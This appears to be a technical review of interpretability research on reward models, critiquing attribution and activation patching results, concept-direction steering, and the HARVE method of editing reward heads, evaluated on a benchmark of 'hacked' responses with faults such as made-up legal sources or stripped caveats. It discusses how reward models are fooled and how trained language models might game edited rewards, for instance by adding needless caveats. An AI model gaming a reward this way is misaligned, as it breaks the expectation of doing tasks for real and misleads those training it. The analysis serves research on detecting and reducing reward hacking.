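| ArmoRM | Safety | MLP 31 (193), MLP 12 (139), attention 30 (101) | +0.075 | 0.556 |

Layers are numbered from 0, so MLP 31 is the last sublayer in the model. It was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every row, compared with about 31 for a component picked at random. Some of this may be due to the size of its output differences. If the difference in its output between responses has a much larger norm than the differences for other sublayers, its attribution will be large along almost any direction. Repeating the count with random vectors in place of $w_r$ would show how much of the pattern is specific to reward.

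The rank correlations average −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In the library's PyPI description, Nadaf calls the correlation "never positive", which is true of the two averages but not of all six results. Four of the six are negative, and three of those have p-values below 0.05. (The paper's text says three and two.)

The components with the largest attributions also differ from those with the largest patching effects. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest attributions were 5.60 for MLP 31, 1.90 for MLP 30 and 0.91 for MLP 29. The largest patching effects were 30.31 for MLP 0, 11.53 for MLP 1 and 6.09 for the attention sublayer in layer 0. Nadaf reports that the late MLPs with the largest attributions had patching effects near zero. On the correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from attention in the middle of the model, with 15.75 in layer 11, 13.94 in layer 9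 and 13.03 in layer 14.

Nadaf also listed the ten components with the largest attributions for each of the four dimensions, this time including verbosity, and compared the lists. He used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For Skywork, the overlap was between 0.82 and 1.00, so any two lists shared nine or all ten components. For ArmoRM, it was between 0.43 and 0.67, so any two lists shared six to eight.

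Nadaf's conclusion that Skywork uses the same circuits for every dimension while ArmoRM uses different ones rests on lists of components from attribution, which by his own results does not identify the components that matter causally. In Skywork, the three components with the largest patching effects were entirely different for the helpfulness pair and the correctness pair. This is weak evidence against shared circuits in Skywork, since it comes from only one pair per dimension.

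### How much three pairs can show

The p-values in the table are calculated as if the 64 sublayers were independent observations. Each applies only to the pair it was calculated on and gives no information about whether the two rankings are related on other pairs. If Skywork's three pairs are treated as a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average correlation runs from about −0.73 to 0.21. For ArmoRM it runs from −0.58 to 0.52. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest positive correlation for either model.

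Nadaf acknowledges that each result comes from a single pair, but considers the main conclusion robust because it holds across six combinations of model and dimension. If both models received the same pairs, the six combinations use only three pairs. The results also depend on the statistic used. For ArmoRM on correctness, the Pearson correlation is +0.42 (p = 0.0005), but the rank correlation is +0.125. Nadaf attributes such differences to single extreme components.

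Part of the negative correlation may be an effect of depth. Suppose a model has four layers with two sublayers each. From the first layer to the last, the attributions are 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, while the patching effects are 7 and 8, 5 and 6, 3 and 4, and 1 and 2. In every layer, the sublayer with the larger attribution also has the larger patching effect, yet the rank correlation across all eight sublayers is −0.90. This could happen in Skywork, because late sublayers have large attributions while a change to an early sublayer affects everything after it. Depth can't fully explain the result for the correctness pair, where the largest patching effects were in the middle of the model.

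Attribution sometimes finds components that affect a model's performance. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) ranked attention heads in a detection task by a score that combines the size of each head's output with its alignment to the relevant direction. Removing the six highest-ranked heads for positive cases reduced the number of correct detections by 257, but lowered the F-score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.014.

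### The two methods look at different tokens

Attribution covers only the final token, but Nadaf's patches covered every position that exists in both texts, counting from the start. If one text has 150 tokens and the other has 100, the library replaces a sublayer's output at positions 1 to 100. Patching has no effect in the shared prompt, where the two runs are identical, but it changes the sublayer's output at every response token up to position 100.

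If the preferred text is the one with 150 tokens, the patch stops at position 100 while the head reads position 150. Patching MLP 31 then has exactly zero effect, however much MLP 31 writes along $w_r$, because a last-layer change at a middle token cannot reach the final token. The same is true of the attention sublayer in layer 31. A patch to MLP 30 can still reach the final token, but only through that attention sublayer.

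If the preferred text is shorter, the patch includes its final token but inserts an output from the middle of the other response, so the resulting effect has no particular relation to the attribution. The two methods match only if the texts are equally long. In that case, MLP 31's noising effect must equal its attribution by the library's measure, because there is no later sublayer for the patch to affect.

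Nadaf doesn't report the lengths of the responses. MLP 31 has a patching effect near zero but an attribution of 5.60, which suggests that the preferred response in the helpfulness pair was the longer one. Alternatively, 5.60 may be MLP 31's contribution to the preferred response alone, and its contribution to the dispreferred one may be about as large. Noising would then have almost no effect even at equal lengths. But this seems less likely, because the library normally ranks components by the difference between the two responses.

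At the other end of the model, patching MLP 0 overwrites much of the information about which words the model is reading. Suppose the preferred response begins "Canberra is the capital" and the dispreferred one begins "I think it's Sydney". At the first position, the patched stream contains the embedding of the first token of "Canberra" together with MLP 0's output for "I", and every later position has a similar mismatch. The remaining 31 layers then process this mixture. A large change in the score shows that the model needs coherent information about its input, as it does for almost any task, but not that MLP 0 has much to do with preferring one answer to another.

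The size of the effect supports this interpretation. If a patch only made the preferred response look like the dispreferred one, it should change the score by roughly the gap between the two responses' scores. Nadaf doesn't give the gap for this pair, but the average for helpfulness pairs was 6.4, and patching MLP 0 changed the score by 30.31. Unless the pair was very unusual, the patch moved the score well outside the range between the scores of the two real responses. The largest effect on the correctness pair, 15.75, was 3.5 times the average gap for correctness.

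In another small model, patching and attribution gave consistent results for the last layer. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied transformers that predict the rank of an elliptic curve, and patched the residual stream one position at a time, averaging over 200 pairs. In the later layer, patching had an effect only at the token where the model gives its answer. That layer's MLP also had the largest attribution, 3.2 times that of the earlier MLP.

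*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) provides some independent evidence that early layers affect reward scores. It looked for neurons whose activity correlates with biases such as response length, and found most of them in the early layers of two other reward models. But a neuron that tracks length is quite different from a sublayer that has a large effect because the rest of the model can't process the text without it.

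### Whether redundancy explains the result

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. On this account, parallel paths compensate when a late MLP is removed, but later layers cannot make up for the loss of the early ones.

Redundancy alone doesn't compensate for removing a sublayer, because the head adds up what the sublayers write. If ten sublayers each write the same +1 along $w_r$, removing one lowers the total by 1. The total recovers only if a later sublayer writes more than it did before, which is called self-repair. Self-repair can therefore compensate for removing a sublayer only if other sublayers come after it.

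Self-repair is well documented in ordinary language models, mostly for attention heads. The best-known case occurs when GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three *name mover* heads copy the right name into the answer, and if researchers remove them, backup heads start to do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's other 141 heads by the effect of removing each one on its own. The eight known backups came near the bottom. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60 per cent of the time. That figure rose to 94 per cent when the heads were ranked by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed. A low effect from patching one component at a time therefore doesn't prove that the component is unimportant.

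Repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it across several model families but described it as imperfect and noisy. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes two sources of repair in GPT-2 XL. Heads that had been suppressing the answer suppress it less, and other components add more support for it. With ten heads removed, repair totaled 0.97 logits (the units of a language model's raw output), 0.51 of which came from the added support. Repair isn't just a by-product of setting activations to zero, because the paper also found it in a smaller model after storing some heads' weights at low precision, which damages the heads without removing them.

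Some apparent repair may come from counterweights. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition researchers read as self-repair is already present in the undamaged model. On the name task, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted pattern were counterweights. If Skywork's late MLPs had counterweights, some later sublayers should have large negative attributions. Nadaf's full list of attributions for the helpfulness pair would show whether any do.

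Compensation by later sublayers can't explain the result for MLP 31, because no sublayer follows it. Only the final norm could compensate. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of self-repair to the norm, which can in principle hide a deletion completely. If the last MLP wrote exactly half of every entry in the final state, deleting its output would only halve the state's length, which doesn't affect the score. But Nadaf defines the patching effect as a change in $w_r \cdot h_{\text{final}}$, and in the algebra $h_{\text{final}}$ is the plain sum of the sublayers' outputs, before any norm. He also replaced a component's output on one response with its output on another instead of deleting it, so the state's length probably changed less.

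Self-repair could explain the near-zero effects of MLP 29 and MLP 30, but only four later sublayers could compensate for a loss in MLP 29, and only two for a loss in MLP 30. Given how incomplete repair is elsewhere, it would be surprising if so few sublayers compensated almost completely. The mismatch in token positions is a simpler explanation.

### Patches that create unnatural states

Another problem with patching is that it can put the model into states that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are natural, but combining the first entry of one with the second entry of the other gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. Patching a single sublayer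 mixes two runs similarly.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move a model's states from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, rewriting states with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping parts of a state along learned directions. All three moved the states further than ordinary variation did. The experiments didn't include reward models or swaps of whole sublayer outputs between two texts, so how far Nadaf's patches moved the states is unknown.

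An unnatural state does no harm if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it can activate a pathway that is normally inactive. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a small network separates class A from class B, and one of its units fires only if $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$ is positive, which never happens on natural inputs from either class. Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class B state $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The normally inactive unit now outputs 0.5, and the network classifies the state as A. A researcher who saw this expected change could easily conclude that the patch worked through the normal mechanism, even though real class A inputs never use that unit.

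Nadaf knows of this work and includes a version of patching that flags unnatural activations, but he reports no results from it for the three pairs. The check measures how far an activation is from the average natural one, scaled by the natural spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance), and flags anything above 2. For normally distributed activations in 4,096 dimensions, this distance is typically about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so the check would flag every ordinary activation unless the code rescales the distance first.

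The library then calls a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10 per cent of the original gap, and "harmless" otherwise. A component that causes the preference should have a large effect, so this rule would make the most interesting components suspect. Grant and colleagues instead judge whether a divergence is harmful by the claim the researcher wants to make and by whether the patch activates pathways that are normally silent.

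Zero ablation can put a model in an unnatural state, since a sublayer seldom outputs exactly zero on real text. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with setting them to their average values in several reward models. The paper uses zeros because averages gave more variable results, though averages might seem the more natural choice. More stable results don't show that the states produced by zeroing are natural.

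### What a matched test would patch

Nadaf's comparison appears to have no published replication. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes a related approach that expresses the reward as a weighted sum of circuit activations. It suggests patching to check which circuits matter, but reports no experiment.

A matched test would use pairs with equally long responses that differ in only a few tokens, such as a right and a wrong date in otherwise identical answers. Each patched token then lines up with its counterpart, and most of the text stays intact. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of what leads language models to add citations, similarly uses examples with a single template and patches individual tokens only where the two texts differ.

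For each sublayer, the researchers could make three measurements:

1. They patch the final token only and hold every later sublayer at its original output. The result should equal the attribution exactly, so this step checks the code.
2. They repeat the patch and let the later sublayers respond. The change from the previous result is the indirect effect. If Nadaf's explanation is right, it should cancel most of the attribution of MLP 29 and MLP 30.
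3. They patch only the earlier response tokens. This measures what the sublayer contributes to information that attention later brings to the final token, which attribution doesn't cover.

Running the second measurement in both directions would help distinguish backups from counterweights, as in the toy network. The test also needs controls for damage that any patch would cause. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used two controls that would also work here. One patched in activations from an unrelated text of the same form, and the other patched the same number of randomly chosen components. An effect no larger than those produced by these controls shouldn't count as evidence about preference.

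The number of pairs matters more than the number of components. Noising all 64 sublayers on 100 pairs would take about 50 hours on one A100 graphics card, based on Nadaf's reported half an hour per pair. Researchers could then compute a correlation for each pair and compare sublayers at similar depths, so that the trend with depth doesn't dominate.

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching with less computation. Despite its name, it isn't a form of component attribution. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the score, so it estimates the effects of all the patches from a few runs of the model. The estimates aren't always good. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested the method on two models that control robots, and in one of them the estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.097 with the real patching effects.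 Anyone who used it on a reward model would have to check a sample of the estimates against real patches before relying on them.

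## Changing scores by moving or editing the direction

A linear head computes its score from two vectors, the final state and $w_r$, and a researcher can change either one. Nadaf adds a concept direction to the residual stream and measures how the score changes. *HARVE* changes only $w_r$, subtracting part of it so that the model no longer gives higher scores to responses that only look good. Both interventions change scores as intended, but they show less about what the model represents than the two papers claim.

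### Adding a concept direction

Nadaf computes each concept direction by averaging the difference in final-token state between paired texts with and without the concept, then scaling the average to length 1. The *reward-lens* library then adds $\alpha v$ to the final token's state, where $v$ is the concept direction and $\alpha$ takes six values from −2 to 2. The resulting changes in score form the dose-response curve, and a line fitted to it has a slope in points per unit of length added.

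| Concept | Skywork cosine with $w_r$ | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
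| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

The fourth column is not in Nadaf's paper, but it explains most of the Skywork results. The slopes are almost exactly proportional to the cosines, which is what a linear head produces when the vector enters after the last layer. No later layer can respond to it there, so without the final norm the change in score would be

$$\Delta r = \alpha\, w_r \cdot v = \alpha\,\lVert w_r \rVert \cos(v, w_r)$$

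and every slope would equal the cosine times the length of $w_r$. With the norm, the multiplier is roughly $\lVert u \rVert / \text{rms}(h)$ instead, where $u$ is the head with the norm's gains folded in. This is also nearly the same for every concept if the test responses are the same.

According to the paper's appendix, the library estimates and adds concept directions at the final layer by default. The near-constant ratio suggests that Nadaf used this default for the reported runs.

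Any vector added at this point would produce a nearly straight line, so the straight lines are little evidence that the concept is locally represented as a linear direction, though Nadaf calls them "a strong signal" of this. Only the norm could bend the line, and the steps are too short for it to bend much. If the state's root mean square is 1, its length in 4,096 dimensions is 64, and even the longest step is only about 3 per cent of that. The slope would typically be about 0.05, positive or negative, for a random vector and about 2.9 for $w_r$ itself. The slope therefore adds almost no information beyond the cosine, which Nadaf could compute without running the model again.

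The slopes also don't show how much a realistic change in formality would matter, because every direction has length 1. If formal and informal versions of a text typically differ by 10 units along the formality direction, that difference changes the score by about 8 points, but if they differ by only 0.1 units, the change is less than a tenth of a point. The library records the length of each average difference before rescaling it, so publishing those lengths alongside the slopes would show how large the typical effect is.

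#### Comparing the two models

ArmoRM's slopes are around a hundredth of Skywork's, mostly because the two models score on different scales. The average gap between the scores of the two responses in a helpfulness pair is 6.4 in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. Moving one unit along the helpfulness direction therefore changes the score by 13 per cent of the average gap in Skywork and 10 per cent in ArmoRM. The models differ more for agreement, at 16 per cent in Skywork and 4 per cent in ArmoRM.

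The ratio of slope to cosine varies more than twofold in ArmoRM, from 0.046 to 0.102. This is unsurprising because Nadaf computes the cosines with an averaged direction, not the one that produces ArmoRM's score. The cosines may be low for the same reason, so they are weak evidence for his conclusion that ArmoRM's reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept.

#### Confidence and hedging both raise the score

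The confidence and hedging directions both have positive cosines with Skywork's reward direction, 0.261 and 0.245, although the two concepts should be close to opposites. The simplest explanation is that the two vectors share a component that has little to do with either concept. For example, the texts that show a property might be longer or more carefully written than the texts that lack it. Adding one unit of confidence and subtracting one unit of hedging would raise the score by only $0.766 - 0.711 = 0.055$ points. The directions therefore give almost no evidence about whether Skywork scores a confident tone higher than a hedged one.

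Nadaf also measured this more directly, by scoring pairs of responses written to differ in one property. Skywork scored authoritative versions below hedged ones, longer versions below shorter ones, and flattering agreement below honest correction, even though the matching concept direction has a positive slope in all three cases. Nadaf explains the agreement result by proposing that Skywork rewards substantive agreement but penalises flattery. That is possible, but length and confidence show the same mismatch. These tests used only two or three pairs per property, so they can't establish Skywork's real preferences either.

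Adding the directions at an earlier layer would be more informative, since the remaining layers could then amplify them, cancel them or leave them unused. A researcher should compare each result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length, and with the effect of adding the average of all six concept directions, which would contain most of any component they share.

### Removing a direction from the head

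Instead of adding a direction, a researcher can make the score ignore it. Fein and colleagues do this by projecting a bias direction out of the final state just before the head. For a linear head, this is the same as editing $w_r$:

$$w_r \cdot \big(z - \alpha\,(p \cdot z)\,p\big) = \big(w_r - \alpha\,(w_r \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot z$$

Here $z$ is the normalised final state, $p$ is the unit-length bias direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 1$, moving the state along $p$ no longer changes the score. Like cosines, the edit depends on how the axes of the normalised space are scaled. Another option is to change the weights on sparse features, as in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025).

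Fein and colleagues estimated a verbosity direction from short and long correct answers to the same school mathematics problems. Removing it reduced length bias both in an older model that had favoured long answers and in several newer ones that had penalised them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

The right strength depended on the model. In one test, they appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. In an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In one built on Llama 3.1, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although a half-strength edit left it unchanged. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the correlation was close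 to zero in both models.

Removing a direction for agreement with the user worked less well. It couldn't reduce the models' preference for agreeing with wrong users without also reducing their preference for agreeing with correct ones, or causing other trade-offs. This counts against Nadaf's suggestion that developers edit the reward head to suppress hackable concepts, since agreement is the example he gives of a concept to suppress.

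### Editing the head against reward hacking

*HARVE*, published in June 2026, extends head editing to several directions at once and introduces a benchmark, RewardHackBench. Each of the benchmark's 1,203 pairs has a good ("gold") response and a "hacked" one with a similar style but a specific fault. The faults fall into 13 subcategories, including made-up legal sources, missing elements of a legal test, and "hedge stripping", where the response drops caveats it needs.

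Two lawyers admitted to the New York Bar wrote or revised the questions and gold responses for the 784 professional pairs, which concern law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each gold response to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of instruction-following. The researchers used 157 professional pairs to estimate directions and 79 to choose the strength of the edit, leaving 967 pairs for testing.

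The method has five steps:

1. For each reward model, choose the three or four professional subcategories in which it does worst on the training pairs.
2. In each of these, keep only the "fooled" pairs, those for which the model scores the hacked response above the gold one.
3. Subtract the gold response's final state from the hacked response's, average the differences within each subcategory, and scale the average to length 1. This gives one direction $v_k$ per subcategory.
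4. Find the span of these directions, meaning every vector that a weighted sum of them can produce, and compute the matrix $P$ that projects onto it. The researchers use singular value decomposition, which handles directions that overlap.
5. Replace the head with
$$w_{\text{new}} = w_r - \alpha P w_r$$

As a two-dimensional example, suppose $w_r = (1, 0)$ and four training pairs have hacked-minus-gold differences of $(1, 2)$, $(1, 4)$, $(-2, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$. The head uses only the first entry, so it scores the hacked response higher in the first two pairs. The average difference of those two pairs is $(1, 3)$, and removing that direction with $\alpha = 1$ gives $w_{\text{new}} = (0.9, -0.3)$. The hacked response's lead falls from 1 to 0.3 in the first pair and from 1 to −0.3 in the second, so the edited head now ranks the second pair correctly. With $\alpha = 2$, the head becomes $(0.8,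 -0.6)$ and ranks all four pairs correctly.

In this example, the edit corrects the rankings by penalising the second entry, which is higher for the hacked response in every pair. The original head gave that entry no weight, so the edit does more than remove something the head used.

With a single target subcategory, the method is exactly one step of the perceptron algorithm, a 1950s method for training linear classifiers, although the researchers call it training-free because it uses no gradient updates. The perceptron sums the differences for the examples the classifier gets wrong and moves the weight vector towards the correct side by a multiple of that sum. With several overlapping directions, the change to the head is still a weighted sum of the average differences.

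### Results on eight reward models

The researchers tested the edit on eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the better response higher, before and after editing. The RM-Bench column gives results on the hard set of another benchmark, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety.

| Reward model | Chosen $\alpha$ | Targeted subcategories | Other subcategories | RM-Bench |
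|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
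| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

The paper's text reports an average gain on targeted subcategories of 21.1 points over the original models and 13.7 points over the better of two fine-tuning baselines, and an average gain of 2.4 points on RM-Bench. The averages in its table are higher, at 24.0, 16.6 and 5.3 points, possibly because the text describes an earlier set of runs. Much of the RM-Bench gain comes from RM-Mistral, and without it the table's average falls from 5.3 to 3.1 points.

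The targeted gains are far too large to be chance. There are about 70 test pairs per professional subcategory, and every model improved by at least 15 points. The edit also did some harm:

- Accuracy on the other subcategories fell for three models, although the text says that it rose for all eight. The falls are under 2 points, so they could be noise.
- GRM's RM-Bench accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2 to 28.9 per cent, and the smallest Skywork model's accuracy on code fell from 44.2 to 37.1.
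- The smaller InternLM2 model lost 4 to 6 points on chat and on one of the two safety sets, which a gain of 12 points on code offset.

The RM-Bench gains are also not fully independent evidence, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ partly by its effect on RM-Bench. Seven of the eight original models ranked fewer than a third of the hard chat pairs correctly. On pairs like these, where a model usually favours the wrong response, penalising what it used to reward is likely to raise accuracy. The same penalty could lower accuracy on the easier sets, for which the paper gives no results.

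#### Why the best strength is above 1

For every model, the chosen $\alpha$ was above 1. For any direction $v$ in the span,

$$w_{\text{new}} \cdot v = (1 - \alpha)\, w_r \cdot v$$

so $\alpha = 1$ makes the head ignore the hacking directions, while a higher value makes it penalise them. At RM-Mistral's $\alpha$ of 2.5, the head penalises each direction 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward it. The edited models therefore don't just lack a bias towards hacked responses. They have a new bias against whatever distinguishes those responses from gold ones.

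On RewardHackBench, a penalty helps only to the extent that it separates hacked responses from gold ones, and the hacked response is always the worse of the two. In Fein and colleagues' confidence test, a confident answer may be right or wrong. This may be why going above 1 helped on RewardHackBench but removed nearly all the useful signal in the confidence test.

#### The fine-tuning baselines

The fine-tuning baselines were weak. Each run trained small adapters (added weights that modify the existing layers) for about 120 or 180 steps on the 157 professional pairs mixed with three or five times as many general preference pairs. The reward head stayed frozen, so the baselines couldn't change the one vector that the edit changes. A closer comparison would retrain only the head, on the same fooled pairs. The current comparison shows that the edit beats a short fine-tuning run on mostly general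 pairs, but not that it beats fine-tuning in general.

### Why fooled pairs align with the reward direction

The researchers also measured the cosine between $w_r$ and the average hacked-minus-gold difference. When they used all the training pairs, it averaged −0.05. When they used only the fooled pairs, it rose to +0.24. They take this to show that fooled pairs better isolate the direction the model rewards.

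But this cosine has to be positive. A pair counts as fooled only if the model scores the hacked response higher, so its hacked-minus-gold difference has a positive dot product with $w_r$, and so does any average of such differences. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine is −0.08 when the average includes all four pairs and +0.32 when it includes only the two fooled ones, even though the consistent difference between hacked and gold responses lies along an axis that doesn't affect the score.

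Selection could also explain the size of the increase. The researchers estimated each direction from about nine fooled pairs on average. If the differences were pure noise spread evenly over about 95 dimensions, averaging nine of them would give a cosine of about 0.24. Real differences between hidden states aren't evenly spread, so this figure is only a rough guide. A simple control would be to swap the gold and hacked labels at random, keep the pairs that now count as fooled, and compute the cosine again.

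Some individual results are more convincing. All 20 of GRM's training pairs for hedge stripping fooled it, so selection changed nothing, and the cosine was still 0.33. The smaller InternLM2 model's cosine for missing legal elements was already 0.54 with all 20 pairs. In both cases, the average hacked response does extend further along $w_r$.

The improvement on held-out pairs is better evidence for the method than the cosines are. An edit based on noise wouldn't raise accuracy by 15 to 36 points on new examples, so hacked and gold states must differ consistently within a subcategory, and the edited head uses those differences. The cosines for fooled pairs can't show whether the original head rewarded the same differences.

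Selecting fooled pairs is still useful in practice because the average difference for all pairs can have a negative dot product with $w_r$. In that case, the head already tends to penalise hacked responses along that direction. Removing the direction would discard useful information, and an $\alpha$ above 1 would make the head reward hacked responses along it.

### Why removing more can help by more than the sum

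The researchers next asked whether their hacking directions were just a preference for polished writing. They estimated a "style" direction by comparing the longest quarter of gold responses with the shortest quarter, using subcategories outside the target set. They then split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. On average over the eight models, accuracy on the targeted subcategories changed by

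- −0.81 points when they removed the style direction alone,
- +5.32 points when they removed only the remainders, and
- +16.67 points when they removed the full hacking directions.

They call the last result super-additive and conclude that reward hacking comes from directions that interact. The result could equally come from how accuracy counts pairs. Suppose a model scores the gold response 0.9 points below the hacked one, a margin of −0.9. Removing the style direction adds 0.4 to the margin, and removing the remainder adds 0.6. Either removal alone leaves the margin negative, but together they raise it to 0.1, so accuracy counts the pair as correct only when both are removed.

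| Removed | Margin | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.9 | No |
| Style direction | −0.5 | No |
| Remainder | −0.3 | No |
| Both | +0.1 | Yes |

Neither removal alone changes the ranking, but both together do. If every pair were like this one, accuracy would stay the same after either removal alone and rise by 100 points after both, even though the effects on the margin are additive.

The edit changes only the head, not the hidden states, and the style direction is perpendicular to the remainders. Removing both must therefore change each margin by exactly the sum of the two separate changes. The layers before the head may well combine features in complicated ways, but this experiment can't detect that because it doesn't change those layers.

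Removing the paper's full hacking direction is also a different edit from removing both of its parts. In a two-dimensional example, the first axis is style, the second is the remainder, $w_r = (0.5, 1)$, and the hacking direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing both parts subtracts $(0.5, 1)$ and leaves nothing, while removing the hacking direction subtracts $(0.66, 0.88)$ and leaves a head of $(-0.16, 0.12)$, which penalises style. The effect of the full removal therefore doesn't have to match the sum of the separate removals' effects, even in points of score. The researchers could test for additivity by removing both parts together and reporting the average change in the margin.

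They also argue that the style direction doesn't just measure length, because the difference between two responses along it has an average correlation of only 0.20 with their difference in token count. But they had matched the lengths of hacked and gold responses, so there was little variation in length to correlate with. Where the lengths differed more, the correlation was often higher. For made-up sources, hacked responses were about 44 tokens longer in the smallest Skywork model's tokenisation, and the correlation was 0.74.

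### Edited heads under optimisation

A better ranking of existing responses doesn't guarantee a better language model after training, because training searches for new responses that score highly. Nadaf had already named this as the open question about head editing. *HARVE* does not train a language model against any of its edited heads, and lists this among the method's limitations.

A head that penalises a hacking direction could create another way to hack the reward. For example, if it penalises removing caveats, a language model might learn to add unnecessary ones. RewardHackBench counts a related behaviour, replacing an answer with legal disclaimers, as a form of hacking.

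Related methods provide some evidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model became more confident and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The same training without the penalty changed neither. The researchers ran four random seeds for each of three penalty strengths. They changed the reward with an explicit formula rather than by editing the head, but both approaches lower the score along one chosen feature.

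Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, the true reward is one feature of a response, the reward model adds two irrelevant features to it, and the correction removes one of them. Removing that feature improves the trained model if the feature tends to be higher in the language model's worse responses, and makes the trained model worse if it tends to be higher in the better ones. The fixed test set is identical in both cases, so it gives the same result. RewardHackBench and RM-Bench both use fixed sets of responses.

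The most relevant experiment used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Fein and colleagues applied their length edit to 512 prompts with 64 responses each. The average correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 in absolute value. The quality of the chosen responses, measured by length-adjusted win rate, improved for four of the five reward models and fell for one. These results are encouraging for removing a single direction at $\alpha = 1$, but they provide little evidence about stronger edits to several directions at once, or about training, which can move a language model much further from its usual responses.

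No later work seems to have tried this with edited heads like those in *HARVE*. Best-of-N selection would be a simple place to start, since it needs no training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two language models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. It would make sense to test the edited heads at both $\alpha = 1$ and the chosen strength, to find out whether the penalty itself causes harm.

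## Reward models with several output directions

The claim that a reward model has one preference direction can mean that its head has one output, that only one feature of a text affects that output, or that human preferences fit on a single scale. One of these can be true without the others. Skywork's model has one output, but many features of a response can affect it. ArmoRM has 19 outputs but ranks all the responses to a prompt on one scale.

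### How ArmoRM computes a score

Many preference data sets began as ratings, but researchers kept only the winner of each pair, so a pair rated 1 and 5 has the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the detail in the ratings by training ArmoRM's head to predict them, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

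| Data set | Examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability of code |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
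| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a language-model judge |

An eighth set, of 2,400 mathematics examples, shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following objective. The researchers kept some objectives with nearly the same name separate because the judges differed. HelpSteer's ratings came from 200 people in the United States, and UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4.

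Each objective has its own row of weights, $w_i$, and its score is $r_i = w_i \cdot z$, where $z$ is the final state at the last token. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and the rating.
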